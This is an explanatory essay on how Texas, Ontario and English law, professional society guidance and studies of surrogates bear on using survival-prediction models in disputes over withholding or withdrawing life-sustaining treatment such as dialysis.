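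Prince and colleagues also discuss negotiation software such as Family Winner, a program for divorcing couples. Each side states how much it values each item, and the program divides the items accordingly. This works when one person cares more about the house and the other about the car. A dispute over dialysis involves only one item, and it can't be divided, although a time-limited trial is a compromise of sorts.

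### Texas: from refusal to committee

Texas has had a statutory procedure for these disputes since 1999. Legislators substantially amended it, as section 166.046 of the *Health and Safety Code*, in 2023. The current version covers only patients who are legally incompetent or cannot communicate. If the 74-year-old man could write down that he wanted dialysis, his doctors could not use the procedure to override him.

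The procedure starts when the attending doctor refuses to follow the patient's advance directive or the surrogate's decision. The section does not set a minimum chance of survival or specify what evidence the doctor needs. A model's prediction could influence the doctor's decision to refuse, but the doctor could just as lawfully rely on experience.

An ethics or medical committee must then review the refusal, and the attending doctor may not sit on it. The patient must receive life-sustaining treatment during the review, which the statute defines to include dialysis. Read literally, the statute would require the hospital to start the dialysis that the senior doctor wanted to withhold. By the time the committee met, it could see how the man had responded to dialysis, which might be more informative than a prediction made before he started.

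The surrogate must receive written notice at least seven days before the meeting, unless both sides agree to a shorter period. Before 2023 the minimum was 48 hours, according to the Texas Hospital Association. The notice must explain the process and list what the committee must consider. The surrogate may bring the patient's spouse, parents and adult children, plus up to four other people, such as a lawyer or an independent doctor.

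This stage is the family's main chance to prepare a challenge to a model, though no one decides any medical facts yet. The surrogate is entitled to the records of the current hospital stay and the related test results, so the family would see a model's score if a doctor had entered it in the record. But the section does not mention how the hospital arrived at a score or how often such scores are wrong, and it sets no deadline for handing over the records.

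At the meeting, the committee must consider the patient's well-being but may not judge the patient's quality of life. That seems to rule out the younger doctor's argument that life on a ventilator would not be worth living. To decide whether treatment is "medically inappropriate", the committee must consider five factors.

| What the committee must consider | Would a survival prediction help? |
|---|---|
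| Whether treatment would prolong the natural process of dying, or hasten death | Partly. It could suggest that the patient is dying, but not whether treatment would hasten death |
| Whether it would cause severe, measurable physical pain that cannot be relieved and that the benefit does not outweigh | Only in judging the benefit |
| Whether it would seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, without enough benefit to outweigh this | Not by itself. The committee needs the treatment effect |
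| Whether it is consistent with the prevailing standard of care | Only if that standard includes a chance of survival |
| Whether it is contrary to the patient's clearly documented wishes | No |

None of the five is stated as a chance of survival, so a committee could not compare a model's output with a number in the law. The first comes closest to quantitative futility, but the committee would still have to decide how likely death must be before it calls a patient's remaining life "the process of dying".

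A separate rule bars the committee from considering a disability that the patient had before admission, unless it is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate. Many models use inputs such as chronic illness and frailty. It is an open question whether a committee that relies on such a model has "considered" a disability, and the members might not know that the disability affected the score.

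The committee deliberates in a closed session without the family or the treating team. The surrogate has a right to respond to information presented in the open part of the meeting, but if a member looked up a model's prediction during the closed part, the family would have no chance to question it before the committee decided. The written explanation that the surrogate must receive afterward ought to mention a model if the committee relied on one.

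### Texas: transfer, the court and the end of treatment

If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must continue life-sustaining treatment while it tries to find another doctor or hospital willing to provide it. This period is now 25 days; before 2023 it was ten. It can start later if another hospital says it would be more likely to take the patient after a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck) or with a feeding tube in place. The patient pays for the transfer.

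The outcome at this stage depends on whether anyone else will accept the patient. A hospital that sees a model's prediction of "1% chance of survival" in the records may refuse a patient it would otherwise have taken. A mistaken prediction could thus remove the patient's last chance to prove it wrong by surviving. A family could also use a more hopeful prediction to persuade another hospital. In *Futility Recast*, an essay in the bioethics journal Dignitas, a doctor with experience of intensive care calls the chance of finding a hospital that will accept the patient "vanishingly small".

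The surrogate can ask a court for more time. Under this section, the court grants it only if the evidence shows a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital. The judge does not decide whether the prognosis was right, so even proof that the model was badly wrong would not by itself justify an extension.

After the 25 days, the hospital may stop all treatment except pain relief, comfort care and, in most cases, artificial nutrition and fluids. The law protects doctors who followed the procedure from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline, even if their prediction was inaccurate.

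The length of the procedure also limits which predictions are useful. With seven days' notice and 25 days for transfer, at least 32 days normally pass before the hospital may stop treatment. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 1% chance of being alive after 30 days with full treatment. About 990 will die before the hospital may stop. It could then withdraw treatment only from the ten or so who survived the period the model covers. A 30-day model therefore provides almost no support for stopping on day 32. A prediction about leaving hospital alive would still be relevant, but someone would have to update it for patients who had survived that long.

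When a patient returns to the same hospital within six months of a committee's decision, the hospital need not repeat the review if the attending doctor and a doctor on the committee both record that the patient's condition has not improved or has become worse. A model could play a larger part here, since doctors could compare the old score with a new one. But the score can stay the same even if the patient has improved in ways it does not measure.

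The Texas procedure rarely leads to a unilateral decision to withdraw treatment. *Futility Recast* reports that, as of 2005, 22 of 974 ethics consultations about futility had led to one. The essay also repeats a criticism by Robert Truog, an intensive-care doctor and ethicist, that the process risks becoming a "rubber stamp" because committee members tend to work at the same hospital as the treating doctor and to think alike. An independent prediction could help counter that tendency, but a model built from the hospital's own past decisions would more likely strengthen it.

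Hospitals now have to report each use of the procedure to the state. Texas Health and Human Services received no reports between September and December 2023, according to its *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025). Disputes may still have occurred, because hospitals have 180 days after the notice to report, so even a notice sent on the first day of that period would not have required a report until late February 2024. The reports include details such as the patient's age, race and insurance, how long each stage took, and whether the patient died. They do not have to include the diagnosis or the predicted chance of survival, so nobody can use them to check whether predictions by doctors or models were right.

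### Ontario: a tribunal that can overrule the family

In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada applied Ontario's Health Care Consent Act to the case of Hassan Rasouli, who had been unconscious since complications from brain surgery. His doctors wanted to remove the ventilator and his wife refused. The court held that withdrawal in such a case counts as treatment under the Act, so the doctors needed consent. Prince and colleagues say that Canada prohibits doctors from withdrawing life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, but the Ontario law they have in mind is narrower.

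The case also shows the danger of acting on an early prognosis. Rasouli's doctors first believed he was in a permanent vegetative state. While the case was in the courts, they changed the diagnosis to a minimally conscious state, in which a patient has some awareness.

If a surrogate in Ontario refuses consent, the doctor can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal. The Board decides whether the surrogate has followed the legal rules for making decisions. The surrogate must follow any wish the patient expressed while capable that applies to the situation or, if there is none, act in the patient's best interests. If the Board finds that the surrogate has not followed these rules, it can direct the surrogate to consent, and the surrogate can appeal to a court.

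A prediction bears on a patient's earlier wish only if the Board needs the prognosis to judge whether the wish applies. If the father had told his daughter, "Keep me going if there's any chance," a model's estimate of a 1% chance would make that wish more relevant.

A prediction matters more under the best-interests standard. The Act requires the surrogate to consider whether the proposed treatment is likely to improve the patient's condition or slow its decline, what is likely to happen without it, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The surrogate must therefore compare the patient's prospects with and without treatment, and a model that predicts survival only under usual care would provide at best half of that comparison.

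The 74-year-old man might fall outside this protection because his doctors want to withhold dialysis, whereas the Rasouli ruling concerned withdrawing treatment. In 2019 an Ontario court held that doctors did not need consent to withhold resuscitation they considered inappropriate. The daughter's rights could therefore depend on whether dialysis had already begun.

### England: what the patient would have considered worthwhile

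In England, if a hospital and the family of an adult patient who lacks capacity cannot agree, the hospital can take the case to the Court of Protection. The judge decides whether the treatment is in the patient's best interests, taking account of the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values as well as medical evidence. The judge can allow doctors to stop the treatment without finding that it is futile. The court cannot order doctors to give a treatment they consider clinically inappropriate.

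In the case of David James, the Supreme Court also explained that "recovery" under this test can mean a return to a quality of life that the patient would regard as worthwhile, even if it falls short of full health. A model cannot learn to predict this from ordinary hospital records, because they don't record whether patients would regard their quality of life as worthwhile. It might predict whether a patient will leave hospital or need permanent dialysis, but the judge would then have to ask what those outcomes would have meant to that person.

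The judge can examine a prediction more thoroughly than a Texas court can when deciding a request for more time. An expert witness would presumably present the model's output, and the family's lawyer could question the witness about the model's error rate. But families need money or legal aid to find their own expert, and the patient may die before the hearing.

For both the English and the Ontario test, a model of the patient's wishes might be more useful than a model of survival. Prince and colleagues discuss a "personalized patient preference predictor", a hypothetical program trained on information about the patient or on things the patient wrote. They say that surrogates predict a patient's wishes no better than chance. That is too harsh, because the error rate they cite is between a third and a half, while guessing whether a patient would accept or refuse treatment would be wrong half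 the time.

Like a surrogate, the program would have difficulty accounting for changes of mind. Prince and colleagues cite a review in which only about 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable. A man who wrote down his wishes about ventilators when he was healthy at 60 may want something different at 74. Prince and colleagues conclude that such a prediction should inform a decision but not determine it, and they advise particular caution when the program predicts that the patient would refuse life-sustaining treatment.

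### What the professional societies recommend

Hospitals without a statute like Texas's often look to guidance from professional societies. *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), written on behalf of five intensive-care societies, reserves "futile" for treatments that cannot achieve their physiological goal. According to the American Thoracic Society's summary in *Managing Requests for Inappropriate Therapies*, doctors should not provide those treatments and should explain why.

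For most disputed treatments, the societies prefer the term "potentially inappropriate". Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* (2015) defines these as treatments that have at least some chance of doing what the patient wants, but that doctors believe competing ethical considerations justify not providing. Dialysis for the 74-year-old man would fall into this category, so his doctors would have to explain which ethical considerations outweigh his 1% chance.

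If negotiation fails, the statement recommends seven steps, which *Futility Recast* lists:

1. Bring in experts to help with negotiation, and keep them involved.
2. Tell the surrogate about the process in writing.
3. Get a second medical opinion.
4. Have a hospital committee with members from several disciplines review the case.
5. Offer the surrogate the chance to transfer the patient.
6. Tell the surrogate how to appeal outside the hospital, usually to a court.
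7. Carry out the decision.

A model fits most naturally into the third step, the second opinion, because the American Thoracic Society says this opinion should verify the prognosis as well as the judgment that treatment is inappropriate. But a second opinion is useful only if it is independent, and if both doctors have seen the same score, their agreement may just reflect that score. It would be better for the second doctor to write down an estimate before seeing the score. The model cannot replace that doctor, because it can check the prognosis but not the judgment about treatment.

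*Futility Recast* points out that under the sixth step of the societies' process, a court could overturn the decision to stop treatment, whereas a Texas court can only postpone it. The essay says this is unlikely to help many families, because going to court is slow and expensive.

The 2015 statement gave examples of potentially inappropriate treatments but did not clearly define when a treatment is inappropriate. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, one of the five societies, proposed a definition in *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (2016). Under this definition, intensive care is generally inappropriate when there is no reasonable expectation that the patient will survive outside an acute-care hospital, or when there is no reasonable expectation that the patient's brain will recover enough for the patient to perceive the benefits of treatment.

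Developers could train a model to predict either outcome, and both would be better targets than death within 30 days. But the society did not say how small a chance has to be before an expectation stops being reasonable.

### How families respond to a poor prognosis

All these procedures begin because a family has not accepted what the doctors told them. Better predictions could prevent many of these disputes if families refuse mainly because they misunderstand the prognosis or doubt its accuracy, but would prevent far fewer if they refuse for other reasons.

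For *Surrogate Decision Makers*, Zier, Burack and colleagues (2009) interviewed the surrogates of 50 critically ill patients at three hospitals in California. The researchers asked the surrogates what they thought of doctors' predictions of futility and whether they would continue life support despite a very poor prognosis.

| Response | Surrogates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted that doctors can accurately predict futility | 32 of 50 (64%) | 49–77% |
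| Would continue at a chance of survival below 1% | 16 of 50 (32%) | 20–47% |
| Would continue even if the doctor saw no chance of survival | 9 of 50 (18%) | 9–31% |

If the nine in the last row are among the 16 above them, only seven of the 50 surrogates would change their minds if the doctor said "none" instead of "less than 1%". A model could not justify saying "none", because it cannot establish that a chance is zero. A more accurate number would make no difference to the nine. Surrogates who objected to futility predictions on religious grounds had about four times the odds of wanting to continue treatment as those with other objections, although the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 14.

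Some surrogates doubt prognoses in general, not only judgments of futility. NEJM Clinician summarises an earlier San Francisco study, also of 50 surrogates, in which 88% doubted that doctors could make accurate prognoses. Most of them said that God could intervene in any case. Some doubted that anyone can predict the future, a doubt that would apply equally to a model. Others had experienced a wrong prognosis before, and evidence that a particular model is rarely wrong might reassure them.

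In a larger study described by UPMC, Douglas White and colleagues asked 229 surrogates and the patients' doctors to estimate the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay, without seeing each other's answers. The two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points in 53% of cases.

To find out why, the researchers also asked the surrogates what they thought the doctor's estimate was, which let them tell misunderstanding from disagreement. They found that of the 122 cases with a large gap, 38 involved only a misunderstanding, 7 only a difference of belief, and 65 both. They lacked the information to classify the other 12.

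These figures partly support Prince and colleagues. Misunderstanding played a part in at least 103 of the 122 gaps, so clearer communication could help in many cases. But in 72 cases the surrogate was also either more or less hopeful than they believed the doctor to be, so correcting the misunderstanding would have narrowed those gaps without closing them.

The reasons surrogates gave for their optimism show why. HealthDay's *Physicians patient families often disagree on prognosis* reports on 71 surrogates who were more hopeful than the doctor. Almost half felt that staying hopeful helped the patient, about a third said they knew the patient's strengths better than the doctor did, and just over a quarter cited religious beliefs. The second reason is partly factual. A daughter may know that her father recovered from a stroke that should have killed him. It is hard to say how much that should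 change a prediction of 1%, but a model without this information cannot account for it.

Surrogates can also misread a number that a doctor states clearly. MDedge reports that in a later study by Zier and colleagues, surrogates tended to interpret poor prognoses too optimistically. The researchers warned that this can lead surrogates to make decisions that protect themselves from distress instead of reflecting the patient's values. A more precise figure may not help these surrogates, because they struggle to accept it.

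*Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, a 2022 study of deaths in hospital, found that every group of doctors predicted more accurately on average than the surrogates, though the surrogates did better than chance. The surrogates' accuracy also depended on how the researchers phrased the question, especially when they asked directly about death. A hospital that wants to know whether a family has understood a prognosis should therefore be careful how it asks.

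One trial tested something close to what Prince and colleagues recommend. Families of patients on long-term ventilation used an online decision aid with a personalised estimate of survival. I.M. Matters (2019) reports that surrogates who used the aid became slightly less conflicted about their decisions, with a drop 0.4 points larger than the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.7). Other outcomes for surrogates and patients did not differ. An accompanying editorial noted that surrogates tended to override predictions.

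The trial's researchers concluded that decision support in acute care may need more individual attention. That fits the reasons *Futility Recast* gives for why families ask for treatment that doctors advise against. Some distrust the doctor or the medical system, which the essay says is especially common among African American and Hispanic families in the United States. Others misunderstand the situation, are overwhelmed by grief or guilt, or expect a miracle. A model addresses misunderstanding most directly. It could reduce distrust if the family saw it as independent of the hospital, but a family that distrusts the hospital has little reason to trust a program built from the hospital's records.

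### Regulation and how a family could contest a model

Medical-device law could provide some assurance that a model works, but a 2016 US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let doctors independently review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on it. A simple points score based on age and blood tests could plausibly qualify. A program that reads an ECG to predict whether a shock will work could not, because it analyses a signal. A model that combines 160 facts might not qualify either, because a doctor would have difficulty reviewing the basis of its predictions.

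European Union law depends more on the harm that software could cause. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must then assess the software before it is sold. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also treats AI in medical devices that need such an assessment as high-risk, and sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

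In both systems, much depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. A company could sell a mortality model as an aid to planning or to conversations with families, and have it assessed for that use. If a hospital then used the model to support refusing dialysis, the assessment would provide little evidence that it was accurate enough for that decision. Regulators also do not set futility thresholds.

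A family that wanted to challenge a prediction would therefore need answers from the hospital to questions like these:

- What outcome does the model predict, and by what date?
- How many patients with a prediction this low has anyone tested it on, and how many of them lived?
- Did those patients receive full treatment, and how did the developers count patients whose treatment doctors had stopped?
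- Has this hospital tested the model on its own recent patients, including patients similar to this one?
- Which facts about the patient went into the prediction, are they correct, and has anything changed since?

The records that a Texas family receives would help answer the last question and probably none of the others. A list of the inputs would still be useful, because a relative can spot a wrong age or an old blood test without training in statistics. To answer the other questions, the family would need an independent expert within about a week, and many families could not find or afford one.

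A hospital could make this much easier by answering the general questions before any dispute arises. It could publish a page for each model it uses, giving the number of patients with very low predictions, how many of them survived and what treatment they had. When the daughter asked where the one in a hundred came from, the senior doctor could hand her the page and the facts about her father that the model had used.
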